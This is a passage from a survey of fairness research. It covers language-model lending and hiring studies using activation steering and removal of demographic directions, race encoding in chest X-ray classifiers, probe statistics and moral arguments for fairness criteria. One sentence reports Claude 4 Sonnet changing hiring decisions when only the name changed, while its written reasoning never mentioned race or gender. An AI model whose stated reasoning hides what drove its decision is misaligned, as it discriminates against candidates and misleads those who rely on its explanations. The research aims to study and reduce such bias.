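Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, generated 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The two applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one had a name associated with Black Americans and the other a name associated with white Americans. They gave the applications to Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, and restricted its answer to approval or denial.

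The model approved 27.27% of applications with white-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. Only 22 pairs received different decisions, 12 favouring the white-associated name and 10 favouring the Black-associated name, a split that chance could easily produce. The model's confidence in its decisions did not differ by name either.

The model's internal representations of the paired applications did differ. At each layer, Tripathy and Buckmann took the representation at the final position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, and averaged the difference between the two applications over all pairs. The length of the average difference vector grew from almost 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last.

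The growth is smaller than it appears from those numbers, because the representations also get longer. The difference vector was about 1% of the size of a typical representation both at layer 24, where the growth began, and at layer 46, where it peaked. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) studies language models that recommend films and games, and avoids this problem by measuring the angle between the representations of matched users. This difference also generally increased with depth, in one case from 0.00009 to 0.074 for race, but in some settings it peaked before the final layer.

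Tripathy and Buckmann then tested whether the difference could affect decisions. They used activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's representation while it is running:

new representation = old representation + α × difference vector

They tried strengths α of up to 40 on a sample of 100 pairs, in which the model had approved 32 applications with white-associated names and 31 with Black-associated names. Pushing the representations of those 32 applications towards that of Black-associated names had little effect in the early and late layers. Between layers 18 and 24, at a strength of 40, it turned almost all the approvals into denials.

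Steering in the opposite direction, by moving approved applications with Black-associated names towards the white-associated representation, changed few decisions. Moving denied applications from either group towards the other also changed few. This asymmetry is some evidence against the explanation that any strong disturbance makes the model deny loans. The asymmetry was reversed in Qwen2.5-14B, a Chinese model that also treated the pairs equally. Steering it had the most effect on applications with Black-associated names, and worked in later layers. A third model, Llama-3.1-8B, also made equal decisions while its internal differences grew, but steering disrupted it so badly that its answers were unusable.

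Gemma's difference vectors are longest in the late layers, yet steering there had little effect. To test whether those vectors were just noise, the researchers added the layer 46 vector at layer 24. All 32 approvals became denials at a strength of only 10. They conclude that the late vectors still carry information relevant to the decision. That is plausible, but the layer 46 vector is much longer than those from earlier layers, so a strength of 10 can be a larger change than it appears.

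Their placebo test has a similar weakness. Difference vectors from pairs of names associated with the same race were much less effective, which suggests that the effect depends on race and not just on changing the name. But those vectors were much shorter, so the same strength setting produced a smaller intervention. A placebo vector of equal length would have been a better comparison.

A model whose outputs are equal across groups in one test may produce unequal outputs under other conditions, and some language models' outputs are unequal from the start. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) gave 29 models candidates who differed only in race, gender or disability. The models trained to follow instructions selected women 13% more often than men and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but disabled candidates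 6% less often than others. The models without that training showed much smaller differences.

### Perceived competence

A difference vector for names shows that a model distinguishes the names, but not what it associates with them. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for an association with expertise. They averaged a model's representations of statements by experts, such as one in which the speaker says they have studied a topic for years, and subtracted the average for statements by novices. The difference is a direction for expertise, and a person's expertise score is how far the model's representation of them extends along it.

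The first task used 2,000 questions from 20 professions, each followed by a remark about the person asking. Steering towards expertise made the models' answers harder to read, with longer sentences and rarer words, and steering away made them simpler. Mentioning a relevant profession raised the expertise score. So the direction seems to roughly measure expertise.

The score also shifted when only the person's race, gender or income changed. Gemma-2-2B gave higher scores to people described as white or Black than to those described as Hispanic or Asian. Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income people, which does not follow the usual stereotype. The reading level of the answers hardly varied with race or gender, but varied with income in all three models. The evidence on race and gender is not entirely clear, because a caption in the paper reports no significant differences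 between those groups, which could refer to either the scores or the reading levels.

In the second task, the models decided whether to hire candidates from 111 CVs, with names that signalled race and gender. Hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups, although the expertise scores did. Steering along the expertise direction changed how many candidates the models hired:

| Model | Towards expertise | No steering | Away from expertise |
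|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 74.6% | 49.6% | 24.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78.4% | 78.4% | 52.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98.9% | 95.3% | 41.2% |

Fuentes and Mueller conclude that behavioural tests underestimate the associations a model encodes, but the Llama result complicates this. Steering Llama away from expertise more than halved its hiring rate, yet without steering, the candidates it rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it hired. Steering along the expertise direction can therefore change Llama's decisions even though the direction is a poor guide to how Llama normally makes them.

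### Removing demographic directions

A researcher can also remove a demographic signal, rather than strengthen it, and see whether decisions change. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, did this for hiring. They first gave models matched CVs and instructions not to discriminate, and found almost no difference by race or gender. When they added details of a real company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. In one such setting, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the name changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

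Their remedy edits the model's internal state v at every layer and every word. They find a direction u that separates the two groups on average, in a separate set of artificial examples. They also compute b, the midpoint between the groups' average positions along u. Each state then becomes

v − (v · u − b) × u

Suppose the groups' averages along u are 3 and 1, so that b = 2. A state at 2.7 then moves to 2, as does every other state, whichever group the CV suggests. The rest of the state stays the same. This removes one direction for race and one for gender. Representation independence requires much more, since non-linear probes may still recover both attributes, as they recovered sex in the X-ray experiments.

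Removing these directions was enough to reduce the gaps in decisions, usually to below 1 point and always to below 2.5. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, even though the directions came from other data with more explicit clues. This suggests that the models used the same internal signal for both kinds of clue.

The edit had side effects, as the next table shows. The last two columns give scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

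| Model | Acceptance rate before | Acceptance rate after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 39.7% | 32.9% | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 79.6% | 79.3% | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 83.1% | 86.7% | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 53.5% | 67.0% | 73.2% | 69.5% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to correcting bias, but this can't fully explain the change for Gemma-3 12B. Raising everybody to the rate of the most favoured group would lift the average by roughly half the race gap plus half the gender gap, or 12 points if both gaps were as large as 12. The average rose by 13.5 points, so the edit must also have made the model more lenient in general. In settings where the models had shown no bias, acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points.

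Other attempts have had less success. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, found directions for race in Gemma 2B and replaced each applicant's values along them with an average across races. This reduced differences between matched applicants by 37% to 57%, but the method could fail when they changed the prompt's format. Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, altered individual units associated with race in three models. Some biased predictions changed, but large effects remained because the information was spread over many units.

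Researchers can sometimes reduce a model's biased use of demographic information without removing the information itself. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, had Gemma-2-9B match names and professions to races and genders. Switching off certain internal features weakened the stereotypes about professions without making the model worse at recognising names. The same approach increased bias in the links between professions and education.

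Less awareness of race can make a model's associations worse. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) compares Llama 3 70B before and after it was trained to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. Explicit bias fell from 50% to 8% of test prompts, but the model became more likely to associate "black" with guilt and weapons. When "black" could mean either a race or a colour, the trained model behaved as if it meant the colour.

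### What a strong intervention can show

Steering shows that a change inside a model can alter its decisions, but it doesn't show that the model uses the same information in ordinary operation. In the mortgage experiment, the natural difference between two matched applications corresponds, on average, to a strength of 1. The lowest strength Tripathy and Buckmann tested was 5, and the near-complete reversals came at 40, where the added vector is about 40% as long as the representation. The difference was present at its natural size in all 1,500 pairs, and the decisions were practically the same.

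*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention push a model into states it does not reach on its own. This can be harmless, but it can also produce a misleading result, for example through a dormant pathway, a part of the network that has no effect on ordinary inputs but changes the output when an intervention activates it. A small component of the difference vector might have no influence at its natural size but determine the answer when multiplied by 40. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), researchers disagree about how common such pathways are in practice.

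Researchers can check how far an intervention moves a model's internal state from its normal range. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), which studies how models report their own certainty, compares altered states with the natural variation between trials. The cosine similarity between altered and original states (1 if they point in the same direction) stayed above 0.99, within the natural range. Adding a vector 40% as long as the original state, at right angles to it, would reduce the similarity to 0.93.

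Interventions of natural size are therefore more informative about ordinary use. Nguyen and Tan replaced one applicant's values along the race directions with another's. In 74% to 85% of cases, the model then made the same decision as when the applicant's name was actually changed. Karvonen and Marks moved states to a point between the groups' averages, which closed gaps that had appeared without any intervention. Both results are good evidence that these models used demographic information in the settings where their decisions were unequal.

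When a model's decisions are already equal across groups, removing the information cannot make them more equal. But if the model uses the name in two ways that cancel out, one in favour of a group and one against it, a researcher could reveal this by removing only one of them. The mortgage experiment did not test for this because it added the whole difference at once.

In another approach, Karvonen and Marks made a first attempt to use internal measurements to predict which models would become unequal in a new setting. Among models that looked even-handed in the simple test, those whose yes-or-no answers depended more on features related to race or gender tended to show larger gaps when the test included realistic details. They had only a few models and many ways to run the analysis, so they did not draw a firm conclusion. Their attempts to predict which instructions against discrimination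 would fail gave inconsistent results.

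## Studies of what ordinary models encode

Researchers cannot change the race or sex of the person in an X-ray as they can change the name on a mortgage application, so studies of medical images are mostly observational. Researchers train a network to detect disease with no fairness constraint, use a probe to test whether its representation Z reveals the sensitive attribute A, and compare the network's errors across groups.

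Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, studied disease classifiers on three large collections of chest X-rays and a fourth that combined several sources. The classifiers consistently underdiagnosed under-served groups, labelling ill members of those groups as healthy more often than other ill patients. Soon afterwards, other researchers showed that a network can recognise a patient's race from an X-ray. A possible explanation for the unequal errors was therefore that the disease classifiers also recognised race and diagnosed Black patients differently as a result.

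### Recovery, use and unfairness

That explanation conflates three claims: that A can be recovered from Z, that the predictor uses it, and that its use is unfair. Suppose a code has one entry for fluid around the lungs and another for sex, and the predictor gives the entry for sex a weight of zero. A probe can recover sex perfectly from the code, but changing that entry would never change a diagnosis.

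A model can use a sensitive attribute without being unfair. Suppose that healthy hearts are larger in men, and that a model takes sex into account when it judges whether a heart is enlarged. If it ignored sex, it would raise more false alarms among men and miss more cases among women. Jones and colleagues point out that deciding whether a difference between groups is fair requires domain expertise. A higher predicted risk for one group may be sound if the disease is more common in that group, but if doctors are only more likely to record the disease there, the model reproduces that difference in recording.

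A model that ignores group membership will still miss more cases in a group whose X-rays are blurrier, so unequal errors do not prove that a model uses group membership.

### Recognising race from scans

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks directly to recognise patients' self-reported race, a task that radiologists generally believe is impossible. Their main results therefore concern what the images contain rather than what a disease classifier retains. The networks reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 (guessing gives 0.5) on chest X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied the training data. They reached 0.87 to 0.90 on chest CT scans from new sources and 0.81 on mammograms.

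The researchers could not find where in the image the information about race was. One ninth of an X-ray was usually enough for a network to recognise race. Networks could still do so after a filter had removed so much of the image that the radiologists on the team could not tell it was an X-ray.

Known differences between patients explained little. Body-mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave about 0.65. Disease may matter more than this suggests, however, because a network trained on data with the same mix of diseases in each group reached only 0.75. (The balanced dataset may also simply have been smaller.)

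Gichoya and colleagues conclude that medical models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different races. They did not test this but inferred it from their own result and earlier reports of unequal performance, and they acknowledge that they established no new disparity.

Race is harder to recognise in some kinds of scan than in others. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) examined ultrasound videos of the heart. Networks predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions, but they predicted race less well and often failed to predict it at other institutions. The experiments suggested that the networks inferred race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups in large patient populations.

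The way a hospital takes the picture can also reveal the group. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, report that Lotter (2024) found that technical settings, such as the position from which the machine views the patient, contribute substantially to the recognition of race in chest X-rays. If a hospital X-rays very ill patients in bed and others standing up, and one group more often arrives very ill, the angle of the picture can indicate group membership even if the bodies look the same. Gichoya and colleagues had presumed that two of their datasets came from procedures that did not depend on race. Lotter's finding casts doubt on that, but it does not show that the settings explain everything the networks recognised.

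When Sutariya and Petersen trained disease classifiers, they used only frontal views, kept one X-ray per patient, and tested on a set with equal numbers of positive cases of each disease in four racial groups. A probe of a classifier's representation recovered race with an AUROC of only 0.64. This suggests that a carefully trained disease classifier may retain little of the racial information in an image, or at least little that their probe could find. It doesn't contradict the much higher AUROCs for networks trained to recognise race.

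### How disease features reveal the group

As in the lending examples, a difference in base rates alone can make a code reveal the group, even if the code contains only signs of disease. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 patients in group 0 and 100 of 1,000 in group 1 have fluid around the lungs, and that an encoder records only this. Of the patients with the code "fluid", 75% belong to group 0, and a probe has an AUROC of 0.60. If the encoder also records a second disease, independent of the first and with the same frequencies, the AUROC rises to 0.67.

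The AUROC of the same one-disease encoder falls to 0.50 on a different set of patients, in which 200 out of every 1,000 in each group have fluid. Parikh and colleagues conclude that recoverability depends on the evaluation data as well as on the model. If an auditor measures 0.60 at one hospital and 0.50 at another, the gap may reflect only a difference in patients.

This effect seems modest in real X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues predicted race from the recorded diagnoses alone, with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.61 in MIMIC-CXR, from a Boston hospital, and 0.52 to 0.57 in CheXpert, from Stanford. Probes on disease classifiers often do much better. This is partly because a yes-or-no diagnosis leaves out information such as severity, but it also fits Parikh and colleagues' finding that ordinary models encode the group more strongly than the diagnosis requires.

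### Whether the diagnosis depends on race

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, examined what can be concluded when a probe succeeds. They trained probes to recognise race from the codes of four networks: two disease classifiers, a network trained only on everyday photographs, and a network with random weights. The table gives the AUROC for telling each racial group in CheXpert from the others.

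| Network that produced Z | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease classifier, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease classifier, white patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Race was as easy to recover from the codes of the network trained on everyday photographs as from those of the disease classifiers. That network had never processed an X-ray, so it cannot have learned to use race in diagnosis. General-purpose image features carry the information, and the probe learns to extract it.

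Glocker and colleagues therefore regard a successful probe as necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model uses race. They compare it to a medical test that never misses a case but may raise any number of false alarms. This comparison overstates the reliability of a simple probe, which can miss information, as the example with two coin flips showed.

They also tested in two other ways whether the disease classifiers used race. First, they trained one network to recognise disease, sex and race at the same time. If race were closely tied to the diagnosis, this shared training should have changed how well the network recognised disease, but the AUROC for disease changed by at most about 0.01. Second, they examined the directions in which the codes varied most. In the network trained on all three tasks, disease and race lay mainly along different directions. They found no strong evidence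 that the classifiers used race. However, they warn that these methods can miss weak connections, and some statistical tests did find differences between racial groups in the classifiers' outputs.

They also re-examined the unequal errors. In MIMIC-CXR, with one threshold for all patients, the classifier labeled 25% of Black patients who had a finding as "no finding", compared with 19% of white patients. When the researchers resampled the test set so that the racial groups had similar ages and rates of disease, the figures became 21% for Black patients and 20% for white patients. Differences in age, or in the mix of diseases among patients with a finding, are more likely causes of this change than base rates. Base rates alone would not explain it, since both figures count only patients who had a finding.

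Resampling did not remove every gap. In CheXpert, the classifier detected 71% of cases of fluid around the lungs in Black patients and 77% in white patients before resampling, and 72% and 78% after. When resampling does remove a gap, it helps to identify the cause, but the gap remains for the hospital's actual patients. The classifier still gave the wrong label to 25% of the Black patients with a finding.

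These results may not hold for every kind of model. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023), by the same team, compared a disease classifier with a foundation model, a network trained on a large collection for reuse in many tasks. Sutariya and Petersen report that the differences between racial groups were larger in the foundation model's codes than in the classifier's.

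### Removing an attribute from frozen codes

*Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (2026) is the most direct recent attempt to separate encoding from use. Kim, Kim and colleagues took codes from six frozen networks for 230,697 X-rays in MIMIC-CXR and trained a linear classifier on them for each of ten findings. They then subtracted from the codes whatever a linear model could predict from one attribute, trained new classifiers, and measured how much worse these were at detecting the findings. They did this for 24 attributes, including many illnesses from the patients' records.

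| Attribute | Probe's AUROC | Loss of AUROC for the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest of these attributes to recover, but removing it made practically no difference. The strength of an attribute's association with the finding accounted for about half of the variation in the losses, and the strength of its encoding added less than 1%.

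A small loss shows that the information was dispensable, but the original classifier may still have used it. The researchers trained a new classifier after each removal, and it could make up for the missing attribute with correlated ones. The removal was also linear, and a non-linear probe could still recover sex with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with 0.91 afterwards. Kim and colleagues repeated the test for five attributes with non-linear removal, and sex and race again mattered least, with an effect about a fifth as large as that of heart failure.

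They then tested whether removing race made the classifiers perform more equally across four racial groups. For each finding, they measured the gap between the highest and lowest group AUROC. Removing race changed the average gap from 0.071 to 0.070. Some of this gap between groups is probably noise, because the highest of four uncertain estimates exceeds the lowest even when the true values are equal. Averaged over findings, the groups' AUROCs ranged only from 0.752 to 0.767.

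The AUROC within a group also cannot detect one important kind of discrimination, in which a classifier adds the same amount to the risk score of everybody in the group. The ranking of patients within the group doesn't change, so neither does its AUROC, but at a common threshold the group gets more false alarms and fewer missed cases. Kim and colleagues did find larger gaps at a threshold, with false positive rates differing by 14 to 17 percentage points across groups by age and race. Their AUROC result is good evidence that these classifiers don't need race, in linear form, to rank patients, but it is weaker evidence about the missed diagnoses that started the debate.

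### Encoding and error gaps across many models

Another approach is to train many versions of a model and see whether those that encode the attribute more strongly also have larger gaps. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023) defined such a test for X-rays and skin conditions. In this literature, a shortcut is a feature that helps predict the label in the training data but has no clinical basis.

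Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, applied the idea on a much larger scale. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, covering four diagnostic tasks, four attributes, six training methods, twelve settings of each method and three random starts. Some of the methods were ordinary, and others rebalanced the data or removed the attribute with an adversary. They measured encoding with a logistic regression on the frozen codes. To measure fairness, they used a form of equal opportunity, comparing the share of ill patients the network missed in two groups. The difference reached 30 percentage points for age.

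| Task | Attribute | Correlation between encoding and gap |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | Age | 0.82 |
| No finding | Sex and race combined | 0.81 |
| Enlarged heart | Age | 0.81 |
| Fluid around the lungs | Race | 0.71 |
| Collapsed lung | Sex | 0.59 |

The correlations are strong, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the networks use demographic shortcuts, but they also note that encoding does not imply use. The networks differ in their settings, and a setting that makes a network fit its training data more closely could increase both the encoding and the gap, even if neither causes the other. Age presents a further difficulty because many diseases become more common with age and change the appearance of the same organs.

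The correlation also may not hold when something other than training changes the encoding. Sutariya and Petersen blacked out everything outside the lungs. On X-rays from another hospital, this reduced the race probe's AUROC from 0.62 to 0.57, but the average difference between racial groups in diagnostic AUROC stayed at about 0.08, and diagnosis became worse overall. Cropping the X-rays to a box around the lungs removed less racial information, but it reduced the difference to 0.07 and hardly affected diagnosis.

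Yang and colleagues also tested their networks on five other collections of X-rays, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Networks that were more accurate in Boston were also more accurate elsewhere, but fairness carried over much less reliably. For detecting fluid around the lungs, with age as the attribute, the fairness gaps in Boston and elsewhere had a correlation of 0.98. For collapsed lungs, with sex and race combined as the attribute, the correlation was −0.50, so networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in 5 of 16 combinations of task and attribute.

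For example, one network trained on the Stanford X-rays to identify patients with no finding wrongly cleared ill men and ill women there at the same rate. On the Boston X-rays, that rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women.

A hospital often has to choose a model before anyone can test it on the hospital's own patients. Yang and colleagues compared several rules for choosing across 42 combinations of dataset, task and attribute. On average, picking the network whose codes revealed least about the attribute led to smaller gaps in the new data than picking the network with the smallest gap in the old data. This is the best evidence in these studies that a hospital can learn something by measuring Z that it would not learn by measuring predictions.

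The evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ suggests. The rank test the researchers name cannot give a p-value below 10⁻²⁵ with 42 results for each rule, so they probably applied it to the 1,000 random resamples from which they calculated their margins of error. Drawing more resamples would shrink the p-value further without adding any evidence.

In the task of identifying patients with no finding, networks with smaller error gaps between age groups tended to have larger differences in calibration, with a correlation of −0.85. This is to be expected, since equalised odds and calibration conflict.

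### What a probe's score depends on

*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) describes an auditor who probes a language model for gender. On matched sentences such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", the probe's AUROC is 1.0. On realistic text, where about 70% of sentences contain no demographic mentions, the same probe on the same model scores 0.70. On a sample of 100 sentences with even fewer demographic mentions, it scores 0.55.

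Most of the fall from 1.0 to 0.70 follows from the share of texts that contain a clue. The AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random pair of texts, one from each group, in the right order. If 30% of texts contain a clue, at least one text has a clue in 51% of pairs, and neither does in the other 49%. A single clue is enough to rank a pair if texts without clues score halfway between the groups. Without any clue the probe does no better than chance, so even a perfect probe scores at most 0.51 + 0.49/2, or about 0.75.

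Hai and Li derive the general formula. If a share α of the texts contain a clue, the highest possible AUROC is

α² × Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) × Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

where s is the distance between the two groups' codes, in units of the spread within each group, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The formula assumes that the codes in each group have a normal distribution with the same spread. In the models they tested, s was between about 8 and 40. At those distances both values of Φ are practically 1, so a score of 1.0 on matched sentences cannot distinguish a large separation from an enormous one.

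The score of 0.55 could be due to chance if the sample is small. With 50 texts from each group, the AUROC of a probe with random outputs has a standard deviation of 0.058, so it would exceed 0.55 about a fifth of the time. With 5,000 texts from each group, the standard deviation is 0.006, and 0.55 would be clear evidence that the codes contain information about gender. Hai and Li therefore want auditors to describe a weak result from a small sample as "underpowered" rather than "unbiased".

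They also give a formula for the smallest share of texts with clues that an audit can reliably detect:

α* ≈ 2.05 × (z₁ + z₂) / (s × √n)

where n is the number of texts, z₁ depends on the acceptable rate of false alarms and z₂ on the acceptable rate of misses. Four times as many texts halve the detectable share. The approximation is accurate only when s is small, however, and the measured values were large. For 100 texts, s = 8, 5% false alarms and 20% misses, it gives a share of 6%, whereas their exact formula for the AUROC implies about 16%. An auditor who relied on the approximation would collect too few texts.

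Their formulas describe text, but the same concerns apply to scans. A probe's score on X-rays depends on which views the test set includes, how common each disease is in each group, how many patients there are, and how much training the probe gets. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) compares a linear probe with three experienced radiologists on 480 X-rays, and reports that the model encodes sex, age and race beyond human levels. The probe had learned from labelled examples, while the radiologists had no practice at the task. The comparison therefore shows that the codes contain information radiologists do not normally extract, but it does not rule out that radiologists could learn to extract it.

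### What observation cannot settle

Suppose a hospital X-rays everyone in group 0 lying down and everyone in group 1 standing. One model uses a lower threshold for patients who are lying down, and another uses a lower threshold for group 0. Both make the same decision for every patient, so comparing their decisions on this hospital's data cannot distinguish them. That would require new images, such as X-rays of group 1 lying down. Actual data are less extreme, but Lotter's finding means that the problem is real.

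Editing a model's internal state, as researchers have done with language models, can show more directly whether a diagnosis depends on a particular signal, but it doesn't show what the signal represents. A direction in that state that separates Black from white patients may also separate bedside X-rays from others, or younger patients from older ones. Imagining the same patient with a different race doesn't settle the matter either. Parikh and colleagues note that a change of group might also change the patient's anatomy, their other diseases and the way a disease appears, and the answer depends on which of these the researcher holds fixed.

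The recorded diagnoses are a further obstacle. In MIMIC-CXR, software extracted them from doctors' written reports. If doctors overlooked a disease more often in one group, a model that detected it correctly would appear to raise false alarms in that group, and a model that repeated the doctors' mistakes would appear accurate. Glocker and colleagues point out that resampling the test set cannot correct such errors; doctors would have to examine the images again.

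## Moral and legal reasons for choosing a criterion

An auditor can measure how much a model encodes about a sensitive attribute and how evenly it decides across groups, but still not know which of the two matters. That depends on what the criterion is for. Psychologists who studied test fairness in the 1960s and 1970s disagreed about a similar question. According to *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, Cleary and Darlington treated bias as a property of the test, while Thorndike, Linn and Cole treated it as a property of how people use the test. A representation is like a test that many institutions may use, and a decision is like one use of that test.

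### Reasons for an independent representation

One reason to require Z ⟂ A is to prevent anyone who makes decisions using the representation from acting on group membership. This makes sense in lending, since a bank that cannot tell which applicants are Black cannot steer them towards worse loans.

The process reason has consequences that its supporters may not want. *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* (Hinsch, 2026) distinguishes procedural fairness from distributive justice. Representation independence constrains the distribution as well as the process, because every decision made from Z must then satisfy demographic parity. A credit bureau that only wants to keep race out of the process therefore also equalizes loan approval rates across races at every lender that decides from Z.

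The reason is much weaker in diagnosis. In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) discuss an emergency doctor choosing a treatment. They hold that the doctor is morally required to use statistical evidence about the patient's race if doing so raises the chance of saving the patient's life.

Privacy is a separate reason. An applicant may object to an insurer learning their religion even if the insurer never uses it, so equal decisions don't meet the objection. The conditional criterion, Z ⟂ A | Y, meets it only in part, because the codes may still reveal the group through the outcome. Parikh and colleagues mention breast cancer, which affects very few men. A code that reveals this diagnosis nearly reveals the patient's sex, so a hospital could hide the sex only by hiding the diagnosis. Privacy is a better reason when the hospital passes codes to an outside firm that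 doesn't need the diagnosis, such as one that plans staffing.

A third reason concerns responsibility for data that one party produces and another uses. Chouldechova and Roth describe the hope that a producer can release a dataset that other parties may use "without any risk of disparate outcomes". A credit bureau has some responsibility for what lenders do with its codes, particularly if it could have made discrimination impossible. But the lender still chooses the threshold and may add its own data. Chouldechova and Roth also report that systems built from individually fair components often satisfy no fairness constraint. Certifying the codes as fair could therefore do harm if it led the lender to stop checking its decisions. This reason does not apply to a hospital that trains a model for its own patients, because there is no other party to protect against.

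### Reasons for demographic parity

Demographic parity makes most sense when a decision distributes a benefit to which every group has an equal claim. Loans are usually a benefit, although a loan the borrower cannot repay may do more harm than good. Effects over time can also matter. Chouldechova and Roth give the example of a college that lowers its admission standard for one group. More children in the next generation then grow up with college-educated parents, and more students may prepare for college because they have a realistic chance of getting in. But models of such effects depend heavily on their assumptions, so they give little guidance on whether parity would help in a particular case.

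A diagnosis is not a benefit of this kind, because healthy people gain nothing from being told they are ill. No one would want a hospital to diagnose breast cancer equally often in men and women.

Another reason to require parity is that the recorded outcomes may not be trustworthy, which can be the case in medicine. Suppose that 10% of each group has a disease, and that doctors recorded every case in group 0 but only half of the cases in group 1. A model that identifies exactly the sick patients satisfies parity. Measured against the records, its false positive rate is zero in group 0 but about 5% in group 1, where 5 of every 95 patients with no recorded disease are sick. A model that reproduces the records has an odds gap of zero but misses half of the sick patients in group 1.

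Parity favours the better model here only because the disease is equally common in both groups. If the true rates were 10% and 5%, the two groups' error rates under parity would add up to at least 5 percentage points. Chouldechova and Roth point out that correcting biased data requires either knowing how the bias arose or judging what unbiased data would look like. A lender sees the loss of accuracy immediately, but the gain depends on the belief that predictions should not reproduce the world recorded in the data.

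Dwork and colleagues object that an employer can satisfy parity by interviewing unqualified members of a minority. This objection applies to either reason for choosing parity. One way to detect such an employer is to compare how often qualified members of each group get interviews. If the rate is lower for the minority, the selection violates equal opportunity. This comparison requires trustworthy records of who was qualified, so someone who supports parity because the records are biased cannot use it and would have to inspect how the employer selects people.

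### Reasons for equalised odds

The rationale for equal error rates, as Hedden (2021) gives it in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, is that people from different groups who behave in the same way should, on balance, receive the same predictions. In lending, errors most directly hurt people who would have repaid but were denied a loan, so it may be enough to require equal error rates among people who would repay, a criterion called equal opportunity. The bank never sees whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

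Equalised odds suits diagnosis better. A missed diagnosis can be serious, every group has a strong interest in avoiding one, and a hospital can sometimes use a later test to check whether a patient had the disease. But equalised odds depends on the records being equally reliable in every group, and the example of underdiagnosis above shows what happens if they are not.

Equal error rates across groups also do not give individuals equal chances. Castro and Loi make this objection in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness* to the view that the error-rate criteria follow from a general principle of fair chances. Suppose a bank approves 80% of the applicants who would repay in each group, by approving everyone with a long credit history and refusing everyone else. An applicant who would repay but has a short credit history then has no chance of a loan.

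### Hedden's coins

Hedden uses an example with coins to argue that none of these criteria is necessary for fairness. Everyone receives a coin at random, labelled with its probability of landing heads, and then goes at random to one of two rooms. An algorithm predicts how each person's coin will land. It uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. Nobody could predict better, and the algorithm doesn't use the rooms, so Hedden considers it perfectly fair.

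Now suppose room A contains 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125, while room B contains 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate, the results are as follows.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins that land heads | 50% | 50% |
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
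| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |

The algorithm violates parity and equalised odds even though the base rates are equal. Of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden considers, it satisfies only calibration within groups. The example also counts against the criteria for representations, which Hedden does not discuss. If the label is the representation, no code occurs in both rooms, so a probe can identify everyone's room from the label. Both Z ⟂ A and Z ⟂ A | Y are then violated as badly as possible, although the algorithm does not use people's rooms.

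If thousands of people went to each room at random, the rooms would have nearly the same mix of coins, and gaps this large would be very unlikely. A large gap between real groups therefore needs an explanation. This doesn't refute Hedden, because one possible case is enough to show that a criterion is not necessary. Hedden also accepts that a violation can be evidence of unfairness, and that how strong the evidence is depends on what else is known about the algorithm and the population.

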